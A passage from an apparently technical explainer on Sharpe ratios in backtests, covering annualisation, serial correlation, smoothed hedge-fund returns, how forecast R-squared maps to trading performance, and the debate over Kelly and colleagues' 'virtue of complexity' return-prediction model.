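| 3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

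The excess returns add up to 3.0%, so their mean is 0.5%. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 5.0. Dividing by five (one less than the number of months) gives a variance of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0%. The monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5, and multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of 1.73.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) reports annual ratios of 0.52 and 0.56 for two broad indices of US shares and 0.61 for a portfolio of S&P 500 companies. The invented strategy's ratio is about three times as high, but six months is far too short a record to show that the strategy is really better.

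When computing the standard deviation, some researchers divide by the number of months instead of one less. Sharpe does so in *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, where he treats the ratio as a summary of past returns rather than an estimate of future ones. In the example this raises the annual ratio from 1.73 to 1.90, but with five years of monthly data the difference is under 1%. Short records also tend to exaggerate the ratio, whichever divisor is used. Pav calculates that with 12 monthly returns drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio is on average almost 8% further from zero than the true one.

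### Scaling the positions

Leverage doesn't change the Sharpe ratio if the trader borrows at the riskless rate r. Multiplying every position by k changes the return from R to kR − (k − 1)r, so the excess return changes from R − r to k(R − r). Its mean and standard deviation are both multiplied by k, which cancels in the ratio. If the trader in the example doubles every position, the six excess returns add up to 6% instead of 3%, but the monthly ratio is still 0.5.

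An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 means an excess return of 5% at a volatility of 10%, or 10% at a volatility of 20%. Comparing Sharpe ratios is equivalent to rescaling every model's returns to the same volatility and comparing average profits. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues did a similar rescaling before plotting their curves.

In practice, borrowing costs more than the riskless rate. The strategy in the example earns 6% a year above the riskless rate with a volatility of 3.46%. If the trader borrows to double the position and pays one percentage point extra on the loan, the excess return is 11% instead of 12%, and the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.73 to 1.59. Market impact lowers the ratio further for large positions.

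The multiplier must also be the same in every period. Pav considers a strategy whose true ratio is constant but whose position size varies at random. If the size varies by about 40% of its average, roughly as much as the VIX index of expected share-market volatility does, the measured ratio is about 7% lower than the true one. A model's Sharpe ratio can therefore fall slightly because its outputs vary in size for reasons unrelated to future returns.

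### When the higher ratio is the better choice

In an example from *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, fund Y has an expected return of 11% and a volatility of 10%, while fund X has a higher expected return and a volatility of 15%. An investor who can't borrow or lend must choose between them based on how much risk he or she will accept. If lending is possible, an investor who wants a volatility of 10% can put two-thirds of the money in X and the rest in Treasury bills, for an expected return of 12%, one percentage point more than Y at the same volatility.

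If the bills pay 6%, X's expected return is 15%, and the Sharpe ratios are 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. An investor who wants a volatility of 15% should also choose X, because borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of Y would give an expected return of only 13.5%.

The mean-variance rule for a single asset, w = f ÷ (γσ²), gives the same answer whatever the trader's dislike of risk, γ. The trader values a position at its expected excess return minus a penalty for variance, wf − ½γw²σ². Putting the best position into this expression gives

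value = S² ÷ (2γ)

where S = f ÷ σ is the Sharpe ratio. Whatever the value of γ, the strategy with the highest positive ratio is worth the most. With γ = 5, a ratio of 0.5 is worth a riskless gain of 2.5% a year, and a ratio of 1.0 is worth 10%.

This argument requires that the trader can borrow and lend at the same rate, chooses only one risky strategy, and faces returns that mean and variance describe well enough, which they don't for a strategy with rare but enormous losses. Suppose the trader already holds a portfolio with a ratio of 0.5. Adding a strategy with a ratio of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.9 with the portfolio doesn't raise the best achievable ratio, but adding one with a ratio of 0.3 and no correlation raises it to 0.58.

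For this reason, Sharpe concludes in the lecture slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement* that no single measure is right for choosing several funds. He also called the ratio "oversold" in Institutional Investor's *Risk Gets Riskier* (2002).

Negative ratios are harder to interpret. Suppose that in a year when bills pay 6%, X loses 3% with a volatility of 15% and Y loses 1% with a volatility of 10%. X has the better ratio, −0.6 against −0.7, although it lost more and was more volatile. Sharpe defends this kind of ranking on the grounds that an investor who wanted a volatility of 10% would have broken even with two-thirds in X and one-third in bills, but lost money in Y. Still, a losing model's ratio improves if its volatility rises and its loss stays the same, so rankings of losing models are of little use to investors who won't mix them with bills.

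### The information ratio

The information ratio replaces the riskless return with the return on a risky benchmark, such as a share index. It is the mean difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* calls it the selection Sharpe ratio. It is suited to evaluating a manager whose task is to beat an index.

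The Sharpe ratio and the information ratio can rank strategies in opposite orders. Suppose a share index has an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 16%. A fund that beats the index by one percentage point a year on average, with a tracking error of 2% that is independent of the index, has an information ratio of 0.5 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.43. A long-short strategy that is uncorrelated with the index and earns an excess return of 5% with a volatility of 5% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. But it trails the index by one percentage point a year on average, and the difference between their returns has a volatility of nearly 17%, so its information ratio is −0.06.

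The benchmark can also be chosen with hindsight. One of Sharpe's methods finds the mix of index funds that moved most like a given fund over the previous 36 months, then measures the fund against that mix over the same months. Sharpe points out that no investor could have identified this benchmark in advance.

### Annualisation and serial correlation

The average return over 12 months is 12 times the monthly average. If the monthly returns are uncorrelated, their variances also add up, so the standard deviation is only √12 times the monthly one. The annual Sharpe ratio is therefore 12 ÷ √12 = √12, or about 3.46, times the monthly ratio. For daily returns and 252 trading days a year, the factor is √252, or about 15.9.

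A Sharpe ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the period of the returns. An exercise in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives 0.0467 as the highest ratio among 30 industries. This is equivalent to an annual ratio of 0.74 if the returns are daily, or 0.16 if they are monthly.

The annualization factor is large at high frequencies. *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading* (2026) tests forecasts of Apple's share price over 5 to 15 minutes, in sessions that run from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. Each session has 192 five-minute intervals, so the factor is √(252 × 192), or about 220, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.01 per interval becomes 2.2 when annualized. If the volatility of a five-minute return is 0.1%, the average gain per interval is a tenth of a basis point, which a very small trading cost would cancel.

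The square-root rule fails when returns are serially correlated, meaning that the return in one period is correlated with those in earlier periods. If good months tend to follow good months, gains and losses accumulate instead of cancelling out, and annual returns vary more than the rule assumes. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the correct factor for converting a ratio to a period q times as long:

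factor = q ÷ √(q + 2[(q − 1)ρ₁ + (q − 2)ρ₂ + … + ρ_(q−1)])

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between returns one period apart, ρ₂ the correlation between returns two periods apart, and so on. If these correlations are all zero, the factor is √q.

Suppose that monthly returns have a correlation of 0.3 one month apart, 0.09 two months apart, 0.027 three months apart and so on. The expression in square brackets is then about 4.53, and the correct factor is 12 ÷ √(12 + 9.06), or about 2.61. The usual factor of 3.46 makes the annual ratio about 32% too high. The monthly ratio of 0.5 in the worked example would become 1.31 a year instead of 1.73. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If the correlation one month apart is −0.1 and later ones follow the same pattern of powers, the correct factor is 3.80 and the usual one makes the annual ratio about 9% too low.

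When autocorrelations fade geometrically, Pav's simpler correction multiplies the usual annualized ratio by √((1 − ρ₁) ÷ (1 + ρ₁)). With ρ₁ = 0.3, the factor for annualizing a monthly ratio becomes 2.54, close to Lo's 2.61.

Lo applied the full correction to mutual funds and hedge funds and found that the usual method overstated one hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. The correction also changed the ranking of the hedge funds substantially. According to CXO Advisory, Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2014) also found the square-root rule unreliable for serially correlated returns, in a study that included mutual funds' information ratios.

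### Smoothed and stale prices

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003) argue in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* that serial correlation in a fund's returns usually comes from the way the fund values assets that seldom trade, rather than from a missed opportunity. A manager who knew that a good month tends to follow a good month could take larger positions after good months, which would tend to remove the pattern.

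If a bond last traded two months ago, the fund has to estimate its current price. It may extend a straight line from the last trade, or average quotes from several dealers who are also guessing. Some managers also report only part of a good month's gain and save the rest to offset later losses. These practices spread a price change over several months. For example, a true return of 6% followed by two months of zero might appear as 2% in each month. The total is the same, but the reported volatility is lower.

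Getmansky and colleagues model the reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in the current and previous months, with weights θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that add up to one. If the true returns are independent, smoothing leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the Sharpe ratio by

1 ÷ √(θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

If each reported monthly return is an equally weighted average of the last three months' true returns, and the true returns are uncorrelated, the monthly Sharpe ratio is √3 times its true value, or 73% too high. The reported returns then have a correlation of 0.67 one month apart and 0.33 two months apart. With those correlations, Lo's factor for annualizing the monthly ratio is 2.08 instead of the usual √12, or 3.46. Using Lo's factor leaves the annual ratio only about 4% too high.

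Cumulative profit is much less sensitive to smoothing. In the model, the difference between the true and reported totals averages zero. With three equal weights, its standard deviation is about the size of one ordinary month's return, however long the record is. This also makes smoothing hard to detect from the totals.

Data from 909 hedge funds support this explanation. The correlation between one month's return and the next averaged 0.23 for funds that hold convertible bonds and 0.21 for those that bet on events such as mergers, but only 0.08 for US share funds and about zero for managed futures, which trade in very liquid markets. Getmansky and colleagues also simulated performance fees as another possible cause, but the fees produced only small negative correlations, at most 0.044 in size.

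Backtests on liquid shares suffer less from stale prices. Getmansky and colleagues cite earlier work in which a correlation of 0.3 requires shares to go untraded for several days on average, which is unrealistic for most US exchange-listed shares.

Overlapping returns create serial correlation. If a model forecasts five-day returns and the researcher records one every day, successive returns have four days in common and a correlation of about 0.8. The correct factor for annualizing the Sharpe ratio is √(252 ÷ 5), because each return covers five days. Using √252 makes the ratio √5, or about 2.24, times too high.

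### Why published ratios are hard to compare

Small differences in method matter little when similar funds are compared using the same method. In the 1990s, the fund-rating company Morningstar calculated its Sharpe ratios quite differently from most academics. Sharpe computed both versions for 1,286 mutual funds and found a correlation of 0.995 between them. Comparing ratios from different papers is riskier because both the methods and the strategies may differ.

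The Sharpe ratio depends on whether the riskless rate is subtracted from returns. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), which builds portfolios with language models, does not subtract it and warns that its figures are return-to-volatility ratios. Omitting a positive riskless rate raises the ratio most for strategies with low volatility. Suppose bills pay 4%, strategy A returns 5% with a volatility of 4%, and strategy B returns 14% with a volatility of 20%. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.25 and 0.50. Without the subtraction, the ratios become 1.25 and 0.70, so A ranks above B.

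Subtracting the risk-free rate is wrong for a futures position, whose return is already an excess return because the trader doesn't pay the purchase price at the start. If the position earns 5% with a volatility of 10%, subtracting a risk-free rate of 4% would cut its Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.1.

Researchers who do subtract a rate choose different ones. *Predictive AI with External Knowledge Infusion* (2025) uses the average yield on six-month Treasury bills and divides by the volatility of the returns themselves, as in Sharpe's 1966 definition. *Asset pre-selection for a cardinality constrained index tracking portfolio with optional enhancement* (2025) uses the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, which is usually higher. At a volatility of 16%, each extra percentage point in the rate lowers the ratio by about 0.06.

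The *Asset pre-selection* paper also uses log returns, as the M6 competition did. The average log return is lower than the average simple return by about half the variance, which lowers the Sharpe ratio by about half the volatility. The difference is 0.08 for a share index with a volatility of 16% and 0.40 for a cryptocurrency with a volatility of 80%, which is enough to change the cryptocurrency's place in a ranking.

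Daily and monthly data give different annual Sharpe ratios when returns are serially correlated. If the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.1 and fades geometrically at longer lags, the usual annual ratio is about 10% higher from daily data than from monthly data. *Breaking the Trend* (2025) notes that a well-known model of trend-following multiplies the daily ratio by √255 and ignores the serial correlation that the model implies. Using 255 trading days a year instead of 252 hardly changes the ratio, but using 365, the convention for cryptocurrency markets, raises the ratio for daily share returns by 20%.

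Idle days can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model trades on only 50 of 252 days, and its excess return on those days has a mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 1%. A researcher who leaves out the idle days and multiplies by √252 gets an annual ratio of 3.17. Counting each idle day as an excess return of zero gives 1.39, which is the ratio for the trader's account over the whole year.

Idle cash should also earn interest in the simulation. If it earns nothing and the researcher still subtracts a riskless rate of 4% a year, the time spent out of the market lowers the strategy's measured excess return by about 3.2 percentage points a year.

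Finally, some researchers calculate a ratio for each asset and average them, which leaves out diversification. If N assets have equal volatility and every pair of their profit streams has a correlation of ρ, an equally weighted portfolio has a ratio of

average single-asset ratio × √(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

Suppose two models each trade ten assets. The first has an average Sharpe ratio of 0.5 across the assets, but its profits on different assets have a correlation of 0.8, so its portfolio has a ratio of only 0.55. The second has an average ratio of 0.4 and uncorrelated profits, so its portfolio has a ratio of 1.26. The first model ranks higher by average ratio, but a trader who held all ten assets would do much better with the second.

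## How does forecast accuracy translate into a Sharpe ratio?

A forecast that explains only 0.1% of the variation in daily returns can produce an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 before costs, close to what a buy-and-hold investor in US shares has earned. The ratio depends mainly on the correlation between forecasts and returns and on how many independent bets the trader can make in a year. Rescaling the forecasts changes R-squared but not the Sharpe ratio, so a model can have a negative R-squared and a positive Sharpe ratio.

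### One asset

Let f be the forecast and r the excess return, and suppose that they are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. The trader's position is proportional to f, so the profit in each period is proportional to f × r. Changing the units of f or r multiplies every profit by the same number, which doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio, so we can give both a standard deviation of 1. The mean profit is then simply ρ. For jointly normal variables, the average of f²r² is 1 + 2ρ², and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

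variance of profit = 1 + 2ρ² − ρ² = 1 + ρ²

Sharpe ratio per period = ρ ÷ √(1 + ρ²)

For a weak forecast, the Sharpe ratio per period is almost exactly ρ, the correlation between forecast and return. If the forecast also has the scale that minimises squared error, its R-squared is ρ². A daily R-squared of 0.1% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.032, and multiplying by √252 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.50. Directional accuracy in this model is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 51.0% at that correlation.

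The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last column is for a trader who uses only the sign of the forecast.

| Daily R-squared | Correlation | Directional accuracy | Annual Sharpe ratio, proportional rule | Annual Sharpe ratio, sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 50.3% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 51.0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 53.2% | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| 5% | 0.224 | 57.2% | 3.46 | 2.88 |

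When forecasts are weak, the sign rule's Sharpe ratio is about a fifth lower than the proportional rule's, because the sign rule ignores the size of the forecasts. With nearly perfect forecasts, the sign rule would have the higher Sharpe ratio, because the proportional rule's profits would come mostly from a few very large moves.

An R-squared is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the forecast period. With monthly forecasts, an R-squared of 0.1% gives an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.11, and a ratio of 0.5 requires an R-squared of about 2.1%.

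Trading costs can easily cancel profits this small. With a daily volatility of 1% and an R-squared of 0.1%, the sign rule earns an average of 2.5 basis points a day. If each day's forecast is unrelated to the last, the trader reverses the position every second day on average. Each reversal trades twice the capital, so turnover averages 100% of capital a day and the break-even cost is 2.5 basis points of the amount traded. This covers the typical cost of trading futures, but only the low end of the range for shares in large companies.

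### Why directional accuracy isn't enough

Zhang's formula, R² = κ(2p − 1)², gives a much lower R-squared for the same directional accuracy p. With normally distributed returns and 51% accuracy, the R-squared is 0.025% instead of 0.1%. If volatility is constant, the annual Sharpe ratio is then 0.25 instead of 0.50. At 55% accuracy, it is about 1.3 instead of 2.5.

The difference comes from Zhang's assumption that whether a forecast is right is unrelated to the size of the move. In the jointly normal model, large forecasts are right more often than small ones, and when they are right, the returns that follow tend to be larger. The trader therefore has the most money at stake when the forecast is most reliable.

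Zhang also simulated forecasts that were three times as large when their sign was right as when it was wrong. Their R-squared was far above the formula's value, κ(2p − 1)². No real forecaster could do this deliberately, because it requires knowing the outcome, but the result suggests using the formula as a benchmark. A model whose R-squared is well above it may be making larger forecasts when it is more likely to be right. The benchmark differs between markets because κ does, and Zhang's estimate of κ is lower for the Dow Jones index, at 0.48, than for the S&P 500.

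### Many assets and the fundamental law

A model that forecasts many assets can earn a high Sharpe ratio with a very low correlation for each. Suppose a trader makes N independent bets a year, each of the same size and with the same small information coefficient, IC. The average profits add up to N × IC, but the standard deviation grows only with √N, so

annual Sharpe ratio ≈ IC × √N

Richard Grinold published this relationship in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management. He stated it for the information ratio and called N the breadth of the strategy. Multiplying a daily ratio by √252 is the special case of one bet each trading day.

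With an information coefficient of 0.02 and monthly forecasts for 500 shares, N is 6,000 and the ratio is 1.55. Someone who forecasts only the whole market makes 12 forecasts a year and would need an information coefficient of about 0.45, or a monthly R-squared of about 20%, to match that ratio.

The bets are rarely independent. When forecasts are weak, the correlation between the profits on two assets is approximately the correlation between their forecasts times the correlation between their returns. If the correlation between any two of the 500 shares is 0.3 for returns and 0.5 for forecasts, it is about 0.15 for profits. The 500 monthly bets then provide only as much diversification as 6.6 independent ones, and the annual ratio falls from 1.55 to 0.18.

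Most of the risk here comes from being long or short nearly everything at once. Subtracting the average forecast on each date balances long and short positions, brings the typical correlation between forecasts close to zero, and restores most of the breadth. It doesn't help with forecasts that cluster by industry, because being long every bank and short every oil company is closer to one bet than to dozens.

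Forecasting more often doesn't necessarily add breadth. Suppose a model's monthly forecast is spread evenly over 21 trading days. There are 21 times as many bets, but the forecast's correlation with each day's return is smaller by a factor of √21, so the annual Sharpe ratio stays the same.

The law also assumes that the information coefficient (IC) is constant. If its true value varies from month to month with a standard deviation of s, the monthly Sharpe ratio for n independent shares is approximately IC ÷ √(1/n + s²), where IC is the average coefficient. With 500 shares, an average coefficient of 0.02 and s = 0.05, the annual ratio is 1.03, compared with 1.55 if the coefficient were constant. A model with a higher average coefficient can therefore have a lower Sharpe ratio, as the decision-tree model did in Wu and colleagues' backtest.

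### R-squared and the market's Sharpe ratio

An investor in shares earns something without any forecast, so the value of a forecast depends on how much it adds. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked this out for a mean-variance investor with risk aversion γ. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the share market. An investor who knows only the market's average excess return and volatility holds a constant position and earns an average excess return of

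S² ÷ γ

An investor who also has a forecast with a given R² changes the position each period and earns an average of

(S² + R²) ÷ (γ(1 − R²))

When both S² and R² are small, the proportional gain is close to R² ÷ S². An R² should therefore be compared with the market's squared Sharpe ratio over the same period, not with 100%.

US stocks had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 from 1871 to 2005, which is about 1.2% when squared. Campbell and Thompson's forecast based on the ratio of ten-year average company earnings to share prices had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a 36% increase in the average excess return. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, this adds about 1.7 percentage points a year.

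Part of that gain compensates for extra risk, because the investor with the forecast takes larger positions on average. The Sharpe ratio rises by only about the square root of the same factor, from 0.37 to roughly 0.44 a year. To allow for the risk, Campbell and Thompson calculated the annual fee that an investor would pay for various forecasts if limited to 50% leverage and no short positions. Fees of half a percentage point were common, before trading costs.

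Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, reported a larger improvement. They forecast dividend yield, earnings growth and the change in the price-earnings ratio separately, and their monthly R-squared reached nearly 1.6%. Timing the market with these forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio 77% higher than timing it with the historical average. With Campbell and Thompson's figure for the market's Sharpe ratio, the formula gives an increase of about 55%, which is the same order of magnitude.

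Researchers can also use the formula to spot implausibly good results. A monthly R-squared of 5% would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to about 0.88, and *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that R-squareds in return prediction rarely exceed 5%. Campbell and Thompson argue that a much more accurate regression would be too profitable to believe, and that investors should suspect it is spurious. Larger R-squareds are more plausible over longer periods, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows in proportion to the length of the period.

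### Negative R-squared, positive Sharpe ratio

All these formulas assume that the forecast has the right scale. Suppose a forecast with the best possible scale has an R-squared of 0.1%, and someone multiplies every forecast by k. Measured against a forecast of zero, the R-squared becomes

0.1% × (2k − k²)

If the forecasts are multiplied by k, R-squared is zero at k = 2 and −8% at k = 10. When positions are proportional to the forecasts and there are no costs, this scaling only adds leverage, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.50. At k = 10 the model looks terrible by R-squared and excellent by cumulative profit, although its information about returns is the same.

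The researcher can easily correct a wrong scale by regressing earlier returns on earlier forecasts and multiplying new forecasts by the slope, which would be about 0.1 in this example.

Random error in the forecasts is a more serious problem, but it also hurts R-squared more than the Sharpe ratio. If a forecast contains noise with the same variance as its useful part, its R-squared falls from 0.1% to zero, but its Sharpe ratio falls only from 0.50 to 0.35. If the noise has four times that variance, the R-squared is −0.3% and the Sharpe ratio is still 0.22. Forecasts from fitted models always contain some of this noise because the models' coefficients are estimates. Campbell and Thompson cite Clark and West's point that if returns are unpredictable, a fitted regression should on average have a negative out-of-sample R-squared, so even a value of zero is weak evidence of predictability.

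*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* uses this difference to test predictors of the US share market. Each month's position is the predictor minus its average to date, with its sign and scale adjusted. The score is the portfolio's alpha, its average return after removing the effect of its exposure to the market. In simulations, the average alpha was zero when returns were unpredictable and positive when they were predictable. Out-of-sample R-squared stayed negative even when returns were predictable.

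However, a positive Sharpe ratio with a negative R-squared doesn't always mean that a model has useful information. In a market with an average daily return of 0.02% and a volatility of 0.7%, a model that forecasts a 1% gain every day has an R-squared of about −200%. It still has the same Sharpe ratio as the market, because the trader is always long. Macrosynergy's *How to measure the quality of a trading signal* warns that a good backtest with poor predictive power often reflects such a bias, or one large gain. The correlation between forecasts and returns helps to show whether the model has useful information. Multiplying the forecasts by ten doesn't change the correlation, and a model can't score well on it by always giving the same forecast.

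### When squared error predicts the loss

Squared error has another weakness when there are several assets, because it weights their errors equally. In the *Journal of Forecasting*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive an error measure that accounts for risk and show that root mean squared error is a special case of it under quite restrictive assumptions. They then examine how much each assumption weakens the link between forecast error and the shortfall in the Sharpe ratio, which is the gap between a portfolio's ratio and the best attainable one. They test a range of well-known portfolio strategies on simulated returns that are independent and normally distributed, and on real data.

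If a trader sizes positions by the mean-variance rule and the assets are uncorrelated, an error of e in an asset's expected return lowers the trader's utility by e² ÷ (2γσ²), where γ is the trader's risk aversion and σ is the asset's volatility. An error of one percentage point therefore lowers utility 16 times as much for a bond with a volatility of 5% as for a share with a volatility of 20%, even though both errors add the same amount to the squared error.

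Correlation can matter even more. Suppose two shares each have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. One model forecasts 6% for both, and another forecasts 6% for one and 4% for the other. Both models have a root mean squared error of one percentage point.

The first model leads to equal positions in the two shares, which are the best available, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.26. The second leads to a long position of 2.4 units in one share and a short position of 1.4 units in the other, because the mean-variance rule is sensitive to forecast errors when assets are highly correlated. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.19, about a quarter lower.

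Under this rule, squared error correctly measures the loss from forecast mistakes if the assets are uncorrelated and equally volatile. Salcher and colleagues report that when researchers use squared error to tune or select models, its correlation with the Sharpe ratio is often weak or even negative. Leitch and Tanner found a similar result for profits.

### The "virtue of complexity"

A recent dispute was about a model with a negative R-squared and a positive Sharpe ratio. Textbooks advise forecasters to use as few parameters as they can, but Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, advise return forecasters to use the largest model they can compute.

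Their main test forecasts the monthly return on the US share market, using data from 1926 to 2020. It starts with 15 predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. To create a new feature, the researchers multiply the predictors by random weights, add the results and take the sine of the total. They repeat this up to 12,000 times, then fit a regression of returns on all the features, using only the last 12 months of data. The forecast sets the size of the position for the next month.

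With 12 features and 12 months, only one set of coefficients fits the past returns exactly, and it usually contains extreme values. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly. The researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. As the penalty approaches zero, ridge regression selects the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Adding features allows an exact fit with smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts less erratic.

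Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Virtue of Complexity*, a later presentation with the same title, that R-squared and the Sharpe ratio behave very differently. In their theory, if the model is fitted without a penalty, its expected R-squared falls towards minus infinity as the number of features approaches the number of months, then recovers as more features are added. The strategy's expected return rises throughout, and once features outnumber months its volatility falls, so the Sharpe ratio improves.

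In the data, the largest models had an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha had a t-statistic of 2.9, above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. The strategy almost never went short, and it cut its position to nearly zero before 14 of 15 recessions. Kelly and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to leave the market ahead of recessions.

#### Nagel's objection

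*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) argues that the model didn't learn any of this from its year of data, which most economists would expect to be far too little. When a regression of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it was fitted on. Each month's weight depends on how similar the predictors were that month to their current values. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent, and giving them the most weight makes the model a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months differ from the current one, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes a smaller position.

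Nagel built a simple strategy with both properties. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline steadily from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. He measured performance as alpha divided by the volatility that the market doesn't explain. The simple strategy scored 0.39 and the 12,000-feature model 0.26. When he controlled for the simple strategy's returns as well as the market's, about two-thirds of the 12,000-feature model's alpha disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

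He then ran two experiments to test whether the model had learned that momentum was profitable. In one, he added artificial noise to the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from the data should have stopped following momentum, but this one kept following it, and its score fell to −0.19.

In the other experiment, he left the returns alone and rebuilt each predictor after randomly reversing the sign of its monthly surprises. This destroyed much of the information the predictors could have contained but preserved how slowly they changed and when they were volatile. The score was 0.23, almost as high as with the real predictors.

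The second result is hard to explain if the profits came from economic information in the predictors. Nagel acknowledges that a flexible model could in principle find a link between the predictors' volatility and later returns, so the result doesn't rule out learning altogether. But the experiment with reversals counts against that too. Although the losses there were not quite significant at the 5% level, a model that had learned from the data shouldn't have lost money.

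#### A simple average of past returns

Other critics think the model reduces to a strategy even simpler than Nagel's. A very large ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero, leaving only the average return in the fitting period. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found that heavily penalised forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the previous 12 months.

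Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, proved that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite and the best forecast is this average. When they chose the penalty each month by testing the available values on the latest return, they selected the largest one 48% of the time.

With no penalty, the 12,000-feature model had an R-squared of −0.01 relative to the 12-month average, and trading on its forecasts produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.45. Trading on the average itself produced a ratio of 0.43. The table shows Sharpe ratios for the two periods studied.

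| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, penalty preferred by Kelly and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The complex model and the average rose and fell together, and both did worse than the market after 1975. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with blocks of the same data from randomly chosen dates. About two-thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original.

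Kelly and colleagues say that the strategy nearly doubles the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding the market. But Guo and colleagues find that holding the market had a ratio of 0.51 over the whole period, higher than any of the timing models. The strategy could still have been useful alongside the market. Nagel reproduces the original ratio of alpha to unexplained volatility, which was about 0.30. Combining this with a market ratio of 0.51 would give a best possible ratio of √(0.51² + 0.30²), or 0.59. That gain is worthwhile but much less than a doubling, and most of it would have come before the end of the 1970s.

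#### The authors' reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity after the penalty constrains those parameters. They also discuss how complex models can learn from small samples and the limits of that learning.

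Part of the reply concerns how to average results. Because the features are random, the original study ran the model many times and averaged the scores. Buncic averaged the forecasts before scoring them and found that performance no longer rose with complexity. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud respond that averaging the forecasts of many small models creates one large model, so Buncic's simple models were really complex. This is a reasonable defence against Buncic, but it doesn't address Nagel's criticism, because he studies the largest models, where the averaging method hardly matters.

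Kelly and Malamud ran their own test of momentum, using artificial predictors that changed as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy failed. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, which removed the volatility timing he considers essential. His own test kept the volatility timing, and the profits remained. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud now think that strategies based on the predictors' volatility describe the model better than momentum does. Both sides therefore agree that this volatility matters but disagree about whether the model learned to use it.

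Nagel has the stronger argument about the 12-month model. His account follows from the algebra of the regression, and it explains why the strategy did better with 12 months of data than with longer periods. A model that was learning should improve with more data. The Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is consistent with a useful forecast, but it isn't evidence that thousands of features added any information beyond a short average of past returns.

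Larger models may still be better where there is more data to learn from, as Nagel acknowledges. He points to models that choose among thousands of individual shares, whose Sharpe ratios were higher with 360 months of data than with 12. Even there, the number of features isn't all that matters. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) found that a portfolio using every feature had a higher Sharpe ratio than one selecting only a few when there were 1,000 candidate features for each month of data, but a lower ratio when there were 2.4 million.

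## How long a record is needed to tell two models apart?

A Sharpe ratio calculated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, which is twice the long-run ratio of the US share market. One good year is therefore weak evidence that a model works. A model with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of returns to have an even chance of passing the usual test of whether it makes money. Telling two models apart can require a longer or shorter record, depending on how closely their profits move together.

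### The Sharpe ratio as a t-statistic

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the true value. A t-statistic divides an average by its standard error to test whether the average could differ from zero by luck alone. For n independent returns, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n, so

t = mean ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n) = √n × Sharpe ratio per period

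*Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) uses this link to draw up tables of significant ratios. With an annual ratio, the number of years takes the place of n:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

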